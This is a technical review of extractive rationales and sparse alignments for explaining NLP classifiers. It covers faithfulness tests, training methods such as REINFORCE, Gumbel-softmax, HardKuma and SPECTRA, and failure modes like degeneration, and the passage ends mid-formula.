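# Extractive rationales and sparse alignments: explaining text classification and text matching by selected words, and testing whether the explanations are faithful

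## What rationales and alignments are, and what it means for them to be faithful

An extractive rationale is a small part of a text, usually a few words or sentences, used to explain a machine-learning model's decision about that text. When the model compares two texts, for instance to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, the explanation can be a sparse alignment, which is a short list of pairs linking words or sentences in one text to words or sentences in the other. Researchers in natural language processing took up such explanations because neural networks classify text well, but it is hard to tell how they reach a label.

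*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) includes a beer review whose writer gave the beer five stars for look and four for smell. The review starts with a general verdict, then describes the appearance and finally the aroma. The rationale for the look rating is one phrase, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The smell rating would need a different rationale, so each rationale is specific to one decision about a text.

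*Rationalizing Text Matching* (Swanson, Yu and Lei, 2020) illustrates the alignment of a pair of texts with two posts from a technical support forum. One writer has many duplicate songs under different names and wants an application to find and delete them. The other wants to find and delete duplicate files, mentions a fairly large music collection with duplicates in it, suggests comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) and is happy to use the command line. A sensible alignment links the two titles, the complaint about duplicate songs with the remark about the music collection, and the two requests for a way to find duplicates. It leaves the sentences about hashes and the command line unpaired. Separate highlights in each post would not show which sentences correspond.

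### Masks and alignment matrices

A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mask is a vector of zeros and ones with one entry per token, and the rationale consists of the tokens whose entry is one. If each word of the beer review is one token, the mask for the look rating has six ones in a row and zeros everywhere else. Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short and coherent enough to read, and to suffice on its own for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Either requirement alone is trivial to meet, since the whole review always suffices and an empty selection is always short.

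An alignment is a matrix *P* with one row for each span of the first text and one column for each span of the second, where a span can be a word, a sentence or a paragraph. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is a nonnegative number that measures how strongly span *i* pairs with span *j*. The two forum posts, as Swanson and colleagues print them, have three and five sentences including their titles, so the matrix has 15 entries, three of which are large in the alignment above.

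Computed entries are often tiny but not exactly zero, so Swanson and colleagues count an entry as an active alignment only if it exceeds 0.01/(*n* × *m*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of spans in the two texts. When the entries of the matrix sum to one, this threshold is a hundredth of the value each entry would have if all were equal. For the forum posts it is about 0.0007. An alignment is sparse when few entries are active. Sparsity matters because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Two news articles of thirty sentences each have 900 possible pairs, and an alignment with several hundred active pairs would not explain much to a reader.

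In any alignment, all the spans of a text that have at least one active partner also form a rationale for that text. Swanson and colleagues convert their model's alignments into rationales this way when they compare them with human highlights, because the annotators had marked each text separately. The conversion discards the pairing, so a good score supports the choice of spans but does not test the links between them.

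### Where the explanation comes from

A select-then-predict model has two parts. The selector reads the whole text and produces the mask, and the predictor makes the decision using only the selected tokens. Lei and colleagues, who train both parts together, call them the generator and the encoder, but the names vary between papers.

In a post-hoc explanation, the model reads the whole text and returns only its decision. A separate procedure then scores each token for importance, and the highest-scoring tokens become the rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, describes two common ways to compute the scores. One uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The other runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple, readable model to the results.

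The word "rationale" originally referred to a person's reasons. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed that people who label training texts should also highlight the evidence for each label. The highlights would give the learning algorithm more information than labels alone, so it could learn from fewer examples. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, then built a statistical model of the highlighting. They assumed that the annotator knows the classifier's correct settings and uses them to choose highlights, partly at random, so the highlights are evidence about those settings. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) replaced the annotator's highlights with automatically generated ones and reported that, surprisingly, these helped a classifier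 just as much.

In all this work the rationale was used to improve accuracy. Lei and colleagues made it an output, presented as the model's reason for its prediction. Their training data contain ratings but no human highlights. The selector learns which words to pass on because training favours short selections from which the predictor can still get the rating right. DeYoung and colleagues later collected seven datasets with human highlights and used the highlights as a standard for judging the rationales that models produce. This makes it easy to confuse whether a rationale resembles a person's reasons with whether it gives the model's reasons.

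### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning in reaching its decision. They complain that many papers confuse the two and that most do not state which one they evaluate.

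The beer reviews show how a rationale can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Reviewers who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others, and Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between the aspect ratings. A classifier could therefore predict the rating for look fairly well from remarks about taste. Suppose one gives five stars for look because of the word "delicious", and an engineer adds a separate highlighter, trained on human markings, that picks out the phrase about the ruby colour. This rationale is plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier would have given the same rating without the phrase. The word "delicious" would be a faithful rationale, but readers would find it implausible as a reason for a rating of appearance. Their objection would be useful because it would expose a fault in the classifier.

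One measured result comes close to this second case. On a reading comprehension task, DeYoung and colleagues trained a model of the type Lei and colleagues proposed, without human highlights. Swanson and colleagues reprint its F1 scores (which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100): 64.8 for the task, slightly above their own models, and 0.0 for overlap with the evidence that people had marked. So the predictor reached its score without any of the words that annotators considered relevant. This is weaker evidence than the invented example, because a selector that passed on nothing would also score zero, and the overlap score does not show how the predictor used its input.

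Jacovi and Goldberg show why faithfulness matters with the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because nothing in it would make the judge doubt it.

They conclude from this distinction that a test of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. A person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The test must not rely on the correct answers to the task either, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful.

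They also don't accept better decisions by users as proof that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. The example is contrived, but it shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

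What should a test of faithfulness measure instead? Jacovi and Goldberg find no agreed formal definition in the literature, only three assumptions on which existing tests rest:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then stay stable when the input changes slightly and the decision does not.
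- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. It then makes sense to delete the supposedly important words and watch the decision.

All three assumptions are open to doubt. The first is doubtful because two sorting programs can return identical lists through different steps. The third fails in any sentence with a negation, because the contribution of "not" depends on the word that follows it. Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the third, and they present the list as a description of what researchers assume.

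### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

At the time, researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that an explanation method was not faithful, by constructing a case in which an assumption failed. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this to succeed against every method, because an explanation only approximates the process it explains. It therefore loses information and must deviate from the process for some inputs. A finding of "not faithful" would then be predictable and would not help anyone choose between methods.

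They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful on one group of similar inputs but not on others. They leave it to the field to develop a measure. They make a good case against demanding perfect faithfulness from anything as short as a rationale, but they do not settle how much error is tolerable. The judge in their example should presumably tolerate less than a programmer looking for bugs.

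DeYoung and colleagues describe the explanations from select-then-predict models as faithful by construction, because the predictor receives only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that such "inherent interpretability" is a claim until someone tests it. They cite as an example attention, the weights that set how much each token contributes to a network's computation. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that use. In a select-then-predict model, the guarantee holds for the predictor, but the selector receives the entire text, and its choice of words may depend on passages outside the rationale.

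Later definitions also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. This definition also replaces "reasoning process" with "behaviour", which makes faithfulness easier to test, because anyone who can run the model can observe its behaviour on altered inputs, while nobody has a direct record of its reasoning in human terms.

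### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two most common tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measure how much confidence the model loses in its original decision when part of the input is removed. DeYoung and colleagues, building on earlier work, give both a standard form. The sufficiency test runs the model on the rationale alone, so a smaller loss is better. The comprehensiveness test deletes the rationale and runs the model on the remaining text. A larger loss is better in this test because it indicates that the model needed the deleted words.

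A rationale can do well on one test and badly on the other. The beer review also mentions a "relatively brilliant finish", so a model might keep its five-star rating after the colour phrase is deleted. The colour phrase would then be sufficient but not comprehensive. Conversely, deleting "not" from "not good" can change a model's decision, even though "not" alone would not support that decision.

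"Sufficient" and "comprehensive" each have a second meaning in this literature. Swanson and colleagues call a rationale sufficient if the model predicts correctly from it, so their definition depends on the correct answers, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of tests of faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues also call human highlights comprehensive when the annotators have marked all the evidence in a text, not just enough to justify the label.

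### The datasets

Five collections of text recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Texts and decision | Human markings |
|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate | About 1.5 million beer reviews; predict the star rating for an aspect such as appearance or smell | Topic labels on the sentences of 994 reviews |
| AskUbuntu / StackExchange | Posts from technical question forums; find posts similar to a given one | No marked rationales |
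| e-SNLI | Two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis; decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither | Highlighted words |
| MultiRC | A passage, a question and a candidate answer; decide whether the answer is true or false | Highlighted sentences in the passage |
| Movie Reviews | 2,000 film reviews; decide whether each is positive or negative | Highlighted phrases and longer spans |

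The markings mean different things in different datasets. In BeerAdvocate, they record which aspect a sentence discusses, so a model that selects words from the right sentence has found the topic but not necessarily the reason for the rating. In e-SNLI, they partly reflect the annotators' instructions. When the premise neither entailed nor contradicted the hypothesis, annotators could highlight only words in the hypothesis, even if the premise mattered just as much to their judgement.

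## Training a selector and a predictor together

Lei and colleagues train the selector and the predictor together with one shared loss function, using only the beer reviews' star ratings as labels.

### One training step

For each review, training goes through four steps:

1. The selector is a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and carries a running summary. It goes through the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection.
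2. The program draws a mask *z* at random from these probabilities. A word with probability 0.8 enters the rationale in about four draws out of five.
3. The predictor, a separate recurrent network, receives only the selected words and outputs a rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
4. The program computes the cost, which is the squared difference between the predicted and the true rating plus a penalty Ω(*z*) on the mask.

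The penalty keeps rationales short and readable:

Ω(*z*) = λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of switches)

A switch is a place where a selected word stands next to an unselected one, and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants that the researcher chooses. In a text of five words, the masks 01101 and 01110 both select three words. The mask 01101 has three switches and a penalty of 3λ₁ + 3λ₂, while 01110 has two switches and a penalty of 3λ₁ + 2λ₂. The penalty for the unbroken phrase is therefore lower by λ₂. The scattered words give a lower total loss only if they reduce the prediction error by more than λ₂.

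In the beer experiments, λ₁ lies between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ is twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, selecting 20 words of an average review (about 145 words) adds a penalty of 0.006, not counting the penalty for switches. The prediction error is of similar size, since a network that reads whole reviews has an average squared error of 0.0087. A modest change in λ₁ can therefore make the rationales much longer or shorter.

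Lei and colleagues define sufficiency by how closely the prediction from the selected words matches the prediction from the full text, but their loss function compares the prediction only with the true rating.

The selector has two versions. One decides on each word independently, given the text. The other goes from left to right and takes its earlier choices into account, so it can continue a phrase it has begun or avoid picking the same word twice.

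### Why the sampled mask blocks ordinary gradients

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter (the gradient) and then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires every operation between the parameters and the loss to be smooth, and the random draw of the mask is not. If a word's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the drawn mask almost always stays the same, so the loss doesn't change. When the mask does change, the loss jumps.

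The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with the probabilities. But a review of 145 words has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, about 4 × 10⁴³, so nobody can compute this average directly. Lei and colleagues estimate its gradient from a few sampled masks, using an identity known as the score-function estimator or REINFORCE:

gradient of the average cost = average over masks of [ cost(*z*) × gradient of log *p*(*z*) ]

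Here *p*(*z*) is the probability the selector assigns to the mask *z*. The identity holds because the gradient of *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*. Only log *p*(*z*), which is smooth, needs a gradient with respect to the selector's parameters. The predictor is easier to train because its loss is smooth once a mask has been drawn.

In a made-up example with one word, the selector gives the word a score *s* that corresponds to a selection probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.2 if the word is selected and 0.3 if it isn't. The gradient of log *p* with respect to *s* is +0.5 when the word is selected and −0.5 when it isn't. The estimate from one draw is the loss multiplied by this gradient, so it is either 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 or 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15. The average is −0.025, which is the correct gradient, and gradient descent therefore raises *s*. But each estimate is at least four times too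 large in magnitude, and half of the draws give the wrong sign. The estimator is unbiased (right on average) but has high variance.

Subtracting a constant from the cost leaves the average correct and can reduce the variance. If the constant is 0.25, both draws give −0.025. In a real review, the estimates still vary because the cost also depends on the choices for all the other words. If "ruby" lowers the prediction error, every word drawn along with it gets the same credit. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions, which for a rationale is the number of words.

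### What the first model achieved

Before training, Lei and colleagues selected reviews to reduce the correlation between aspect ratings. For each aspect, they fitted a linear model to predict its rating from the others, and kept the reviews on which this model was most wrong. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, in which, for instance, a beer might look good but smell bad. They left out taste because its rating still had a correlation above 50% with the overall score.

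They then measured precision on the reviews whose sentences have topic labels. For the attention baseline, they took the words with the highest attention weights. The other baseline was a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that works on single words and word pairs.

| Method | Look: precision (words selected) | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% (13%) | 21.6% (7%) | 24.9% (7%) |
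| Attention | 80.6% (13%) | 88.4% (7%) | 65.3% (7%) |
| Selector, independent choices | 94.8% (13%) | 93.8% (7%) | 79.3% (7%) |
| Selector, sequential choices | 96.3% (14%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.2% (7%) |

Precision is the share of selected words that fall inside a sentence about the right aspect. In an average review, the sequential selector picks about 20 words for appearance, and fewer than one lies outside the sentences about appearance. It picks about ten words for palate, and two lie outside the sentences about palate.

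The selector thus finds the right topic without training on topic labels, but the score tests little else. Any word from the right sentence counts as correct, even "the", so a selector that skipped the decisive adjective and chose the words around it would score just as well. The score also ignores recall, so a rationale can omit most of what the reviewer wrote about the aspect. The result also depends on the filtered training data, because in the unfiltered reviews, remarks about other aspects would have helped predict the rating too.

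The comparison with attention is also slightly uneven, because the attention network predicts from all the words and is not trained to concentrate on 7% or 13% of them.

Lei and colleagues use AskUbuntu to test rationales without human highlights. The model ranks 20 candidate questions by their similarity to a given question, and Lei and colleagues compare rankings based on rationales with rankings based on other parts of the text. They score the rankings by mean average precision (MAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when all the similar questions come first.

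| Text used | Share of words | MAP on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 10.1% | 60.0 |
| Bodies only | 89.9% | 53.0 |
| Rationales, sequential choices | 11.6% | 54.6 |
| Rationales, sequential choices | 32.8% | 55.6 |
| Rationales, independent choices | 9.7% | 53.6 |
| Rationales, independent choices | 19.7% | 52.6 |

The best rationales beat the full bodies by 2.6 points, so the selector removes some distracting text. But it had access to the titles as well as the bodies. If it had learned to select the title every time, it would have used about a tenth of the words and presumably scored close to 60. Lei and colleagues describe their rationales as coming close to the titles, and the best run equals the titles on the development questions, at 56.5, but falls 4.4 points short on the test questions. They point out that the rationales sometimes contain error messages from the body,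 which help to match questions and which titles usually lack.

### Replacing the yes-or-no choice with a smooth one

Later work mostly tried to avoid the noisy gradient. One way is to let the mask take values between 0 and 1 during training, so that small changes in the selector produce small changes in the predictor's input. For example, a word with mask value 0.7 reaches the predictor as its usual vector multiplied by 0.7.

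Jang and colleagues designed a smooth substitute for a random choice among *k* options with probabilities π₁ to πₖ. They draw a random number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each option, convert it to *g*ᵢ = −log(−log *u*ᵢ), which is called Gumbel noise, and compute

*y*ᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/τ)

Picking the option with the largest log πᵢ + *g*ᵢ would draw each option with exactly the right probability. The formula replaces that pick with a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one. The noise doesn't depend on the parameters, so once it is fixed, the weights change smoothly with the probabilities and can be differentiated in the usual way.

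For a rationale, each word has two options, in or out. Suppose the probability of "in" is 0.6 and the noise adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "in". With the temperature τ at 1, the word's mask value is 0.71. With τ at 0.1, it is 0.9999, which is practically a yes-or-no choice. But a low temperature makes the gradient erratic. In this example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the response of the mask value to a small change in the log-odds of selection from 0.2 to 0.001, while a draw near the midpoint would have a response of 2.5 at the lower temperature. Most draws therefore give the selector almost no gradient, and a few give it a large one. A high temperature gives steadier gradients, but the predictor then trains on partly masked words, which do not occur when the mask consists of zeros and ones. The gradient is biased with respect to the yes-or-no model that the researcher wants. Jang and colleagues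 start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

They also describe a "straight-through" variant, which rounds the mask to zeros and ones to compute the prediction but uses the smooth mask to compute gradients. The predictor then gets only whole words, but the gradient is that of a slightly different function from the one used to compute the loss.

In their tests, Gumbel-softmax clearly beat the score-function estimator. When networks with binary units completed the lower half of a handwritten digit, the loss was 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 72.0 with the score-function estimator (lower is better). These were small images, though, and the advantage was less consistent on text.

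### Masks that can be exactly zero or one

Gumbel-softmax values come close to 0 and 1 but never reach them, so during training no word is completely absent. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, introduced a distribution, HardKuma, whose draws are often exactly 0 or exactly 1. They construct it in three steps:

- Draw a number *k* between 0 and 1 from the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers *a* and *b* that the selector sets for each word. Its cumulative distribution is *F*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *k*ᵃ)ᵇ.
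- Stretch the result to a wider interval from *l* to *r*, for instance from −0.1 to 1.1, by computing *t* = *l* + (*r* − *l*)*k*.
- Set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

All the probability in the overhanging ends collapses onto the two end points:

P(0) = *F*(−*l*/(*r* − *l*)) and P(1) = 1 − *F*((1 − *l*)/(*r* − *l*))

With *a* = *b* = 0.5 and the interval from −0.1 to 1.1, a word's mask value is exactly 0 with probability 0.16, exactly 1 with probability 0.21 and a fraction otherwise. As with Gumbel noise, the randomness comes from a uniform number *u* that doesn't depend on the parameters. For example, *u* = 0.1 gives a mask value of 0, *u* = 0.5 gives 0.575 and *u* = 0.9 gives 1. The gradient is unbiased for this partly continuous model. When the last step sets a word's mask value to 0 or 1, no gradient passes back through that word, so the selector learns from the prediction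 error only through fractional draws.

The formula for P(0) also gives better control of length. Lei and colleagues penalise the length of each sampled mask with a fixed weight, and the researcher finds out after training how long the rationales have become. With HardKuma, the expected number of selected words is the sum of 1 − P(0) over all the words, which is exact, smooth and quick to compute. Bastings and colleagues set a target, say 13% of the text, and use Lagrangian relaxation to adjust the weight during training, raising it while the expected length is above the target and lowering it while the length is below. When they tried this with the original yes-or-no sampling, training became unstable, and in some cases the model selected every word.

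On the beer reviews, their precision was 98.1% for look, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, at the same selection rates as before. Their reimplementation of the earlier model reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%, so the improvement is clear only for palate. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, HardKuma selected about 40% of the words and classified 45.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 42.2% for the yes-or-no model and 47.4% for a network given the full text.

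HardKuma can still leave some fractions in the finished rationale. At test time, the program determines whether 0, 1 or something in between is most likely for each word. If it is something in between, as in the example above, the word gets a fractional value. A reader who sees the word highlighted can't tell that the predictor received it at, say, half strength.

### Selecting without sampling

Another group of methods drops randomness altogether and computes a sparse mask directly from the selector's scores. The simplest is sparsemax, from Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. Softmax gives every word a positive weight, however small. Sparsemax instead returns the list of nonnegative weights summing to one that lies closest to the scores in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. In practice this means subtracting a threshold τ, unrelated to the temperature above, from every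 score and setting negative results to zero:

weight of word *i* = max(0, *s*ᵢ − τ), with τ chosen so that the weights sum to one

For four words with scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.55 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0. Softmax would give 0.44, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The gradient is exact and simple. For example, raising the first score by 0.1 moves 0.05 of weight from the second word to the first. A word with zero weight receives no gradient from that text. If it was wrongly excluded, it can return only if training on other texts raises its score above the threshold, or if the other words' scores change so that the threshold falls below its score.

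Sparsemax does not directly control the number of words selected, because the number of nonzero weights depends on how far apart the scores are. It also does not favour phrases over scattered words. A variant called fusedmax penalises differences between neighbouring weights, but this can flatten the weights across the entire text.

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, keep the exact gradients and add both kinds of control. Their selection layer finds the mask that maximises

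Σ *s*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + Σ *r*ᵢ*z*ᵢ*z*ᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ *z*ᵢ²

with every *z*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and their sum at most a budget *B*. The middle term pays a bonus *r*ᵢ whenever two neighbouring words are both in the rationale. The mask 01101 earns one such bonus and 01110 earns two, so phrases win here as they do under the switch penalty. The squared term makes the solution respond smoothly to the scores. In the four-word example, with no bonus and a budget of two words, the mask is 1, 0.85, 0.15 and 0. At test time the program in effect magnifies the scores a thousandfold, which pushes the values very close to 0 or 1.

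SPECTRA's budget is a hard limit on every text, whereas HardKuma's target applies to an average. But SPECTRA trains more slowly. On a set of long film reviews, one pass through the training data took 600 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for either HardKuma or the score-function method.

| Method | Mask during training | Gradient | Control of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | Sampled zeros and ones | Unbiased, high variance | Fixed price per word |
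| Gumbel-softmax | Sampled fractions | Biased for a yes-or-no mask, lower variance at high temperature | Fixed price per word |
| HardKuma | Sampled zeros, ones and fractions | Unbiased for its own partly continuous mask | Target for the average length |
| Sparsemax | Computed weights summing to one | Exact, no sampling | None |
| SPECTRA | Computed values between 0 and 1 | Exact, no sampling | Hard maximum for each text |

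The last four methods replace the original yes-or-no problem with one that is easier to train on, so none of them follows the true gradient of the original. Where a method computes an exact gradient, it is exact only for the smooth problem that the method solves.

### A direct comparison

Guerreiro and Martins trained all these methods on the same data with five random seeds, which fix the starting parameters and the random draws. Two of their datasets, beer reviews (appearance) and hotel reviews (location), have human markings at the sentence level. The table gives the mean and, in brackets, the lowest and highest of the five runs. Overlap with the human markings is an F1 score from 0 to 1.

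| Method | Hotels: label F1 | Beer: overlap | Hotels: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.62 (0.34–0.72) | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) | 0.14 (0.12–0.15) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) | 0.36 (0.29–0.48) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| Sparsemax | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
| Fusedmax | 0.85 (0.77–0.90) | 0.39 (0.29–0.53) | 0.25 (0.09–0.31) |
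| SPECTRA | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

The ranges across seeds are more informative than the means. HardKuma has the best run on the beer reviews and also the worst, because with some seeds it selected nothing. Fusedmax selected between 3% and 98% of a beer review, depending on the seed. SPECTRA's runs are close together on every measure, which matters to someone who can train only once.

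The score-function and Gumbel-softmax models tended to select either the whole text or none of it, so Guerreiro and Martins cut the rationales to a fixed length afterwards. The rows above give results for the best-scoring unbroken span. When they took the highest-scoring single words instead, Gumbel-softmax predicted better than the score function on hotel reviews (0.83 against 0.66) but worse on news topics (0.78 against 0.92). Lower gradient variance evidently does not guarantee a better model.

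The ranking is tentative, partly because the people who ran the comparison also invented one of the methods and tuned all the settings by hand. The hotel test set has only 200 reviews, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.91 is a difference of only a few reviews. Because the annotators marked whole sentences, the overlap score also favours methods designed to select phrases over sparsemax, which isn't. The score-function method's low F1 scores seem inconsistent with the 96.3% precision reported earlier. This is partly because F1 penalises a rationale for leaving out marked words and precision doesn't, and probably partly because of tuning.

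### Selecting pairs of words

Several of these methods can also produce alignments if the mask has one entry for each pair of words instead of one for each word. Bastings and colleagues did this for premises and hypotheses in SNLI, the dataset to which e-SNLI adds highlights. Only 8.5% of the word pairs kept a nonzero weight, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.5%.

Guerreiro and Martins let each word have at most one partner, and their strictest version allows only four pairs in total. They also test a predictor that has access to the premise only through the alignment. This restriction lowers the F1 score on SNLI from 0.86 to 0.85 with at most one partner per word, and from 0.85 to 0.82 with the four-pair limit. On MNLI, a more varied dataset of the same kind, it lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.68 with a limit of six pairs. A model that still has the complete premise can use a small alignment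 with little loss in score, because its prediction doesn't have to depend on the alignment.

One of their experiments suggests that an alignment can leave out an important part of how a model makes its predictions. They tested a model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that assume entailment whenever the words overlap. The model made this assumption and got about 1% or fewer of the non-entailment cases right. After they added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, it got practically all of them right. Yet the alignments looked much the same before and after, although they judged this by inspecting examples and did not measure it. The change was in how the predictor used the aligned words, which an alignment doesn't show.

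### Letting a transformer judge its own rationale

Most of the models so far are small recurrent networks. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) adapts the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It replaces the separate selector and predictor with a single model that receives the full text and outputs the class probabilities and, for each class, a mask value for every token.

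They shape the mask so that it favours long spans. For each token *i* the model outputs a weight *w*ᵢ and a width σᵢ, and the mask value of token *j* is

*m*ⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · exp(−*d*(*i*, *j*)²/σᵢ) )

where *d* is the distance between the two tokens and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A penalty pulls the widths towards 3. At that width a token passes 72% of its weight to its direct neighbour, 26% to the next token and 5% to the one after that, so isolated selections become rare.

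Training then uses the masks to make two altered copies of the text. In one, the tokens outside the rationale fade towards an uninformative filler, and in the other, the tokens inside it do. The same model classifies both copies. The loss is low if the model classifies the copy with the rationale correctly and the copy without it incorrectly. Every step is differentiable, so the method needs no sampling. Further penalties keep the masks small.

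The classifier learns only from the unaltered text. When the model processes the altered copies, it is treated as fixed, and the resulting gradients change only how it computes the masks from the full text. Because the predictor never adapts to the rationales, Brinner and Zarrieß expect no loss of accuracy and none of the failures in which selector and predictor develop a private code. The table shows their results on the Movie Reviews dataset, with Shapley value sampling for comparison. This post-hoc method measures each token's effect over many random orders of removal.

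| Method | Label F1 | Token overlap | Span overlap | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate selector and predictor | 0.930 | 0.449 | 0.113 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Standard classifier with Shapley sampling | 0.965 | 0.390 | 0.082 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| Self-training | 0.975 | 0.466 | 0.203 | −0.029 | 0.851 |
| Model trained on human highlights | 0.980 | 0.514 | 0.144 | 0.001 | 0.638 |

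The separate selector and predictor are a transformer version of the 2016 design. Self-training matches or beats them on every measure here. It nearly matches the model trained on human highlights in token overlap and exceeds it in span overlap. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the higher span overlap to the test highlights being more extensive than the training highlights.

Their other dataset, INAS, has 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, and the task is to name the hypothesis each paper addresses. Self-training again had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.697 against 0.367 for the separate selector and predictor, and matched the accuracy of a standard classifier. But its sufficiency was worse, at 0.088 against −0.052.

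The comprehensiveness scores make the method look somewhat better than it is, because its training objective directly rewards masks whose removal destroys the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures almost the same thing. The older design has no such term, so its selector is not trained to collect all the evidence when a few phrases are enough. The claim that the masks resemble human highlights without supervision also needs qualifying, because Brinner and Zarrieß used human highlights on validation texts to decide which stage of training to keep.

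A larger difference is that the decision comes from the full text, so this is no longer a select-then-predict model. The mask is the model's separately trained estimate of which tokens mattered. The method therefore loses the older design's one guarantee, that unselected words cannot reach the predictor.

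## How joint training comes to select the wrong words

Joint training rewards the selector and the predictor for getting correct labels from few words, even if those words don't make sense as a reason for the label. Researchers have described three ways training can succeed with a bad rationale. In degeneration, the selector and predictor come to use a meaningless token as a code for the label. In interlocking, the predictor has adapted to a poor early selection, so a better selection would at first raise the loss. With a spurious correlation, the rationale consists of words that tend to accompany the label but aren't the reason for it.

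### A meaningless word as a code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates degeneration with a selector that picks only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can infer the label from the word's position alone. This rationale is short, unbroken and sufficient for the correct label, so it does well on every term of the usual loss function, but it doesn't explain what makes the text negative or positive.

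The code works only if the selector can already predict the label from the full text. The selector then classifies the text, and the predictor only decodes the result. This is an extreme case of label leakage, because the choice of token carries information that the token itself does not.

To look for degeneration in practice, they cut beer reviews down to the sentences about appearance and trained Lei and colleagues' model on them. They penalised rationales with more than three pieces or more than a fifth of the words. The model tended to select colours. One positive review mentioned a huge tan head and thick lacing (foam that clings to the glass), but the rationale was "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the model's two parts can use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The model classified 76.4% of the development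 reviews correctly, compared with 82.3% for a network that read the full text. This suggests degeneration but doesn't prove it, because some drinkers may prefer dark beers, which would make colour a real clue.

DeYoung and colleagues found zero overlap with human evidence on MultiRC, which may be a more extreme case. The same model had zero overlap on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, and still predicted labels.

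Yu, Chang and colleagues expect more trouble with two classes than with numerical ratings, which give the selector finer feedback. When their version of the 2016 model selected 10% of the words, it reached 90.1% precision with ratings and 86.1% with two classes.

### Checking the words left behind

If the rationale is only a code, the words that really bear on the label remain outside it. Yu, Chang and colleagues therefore add a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector pays a penalty of

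max(0, *L*ₚ − *L*꜀ + *h*)

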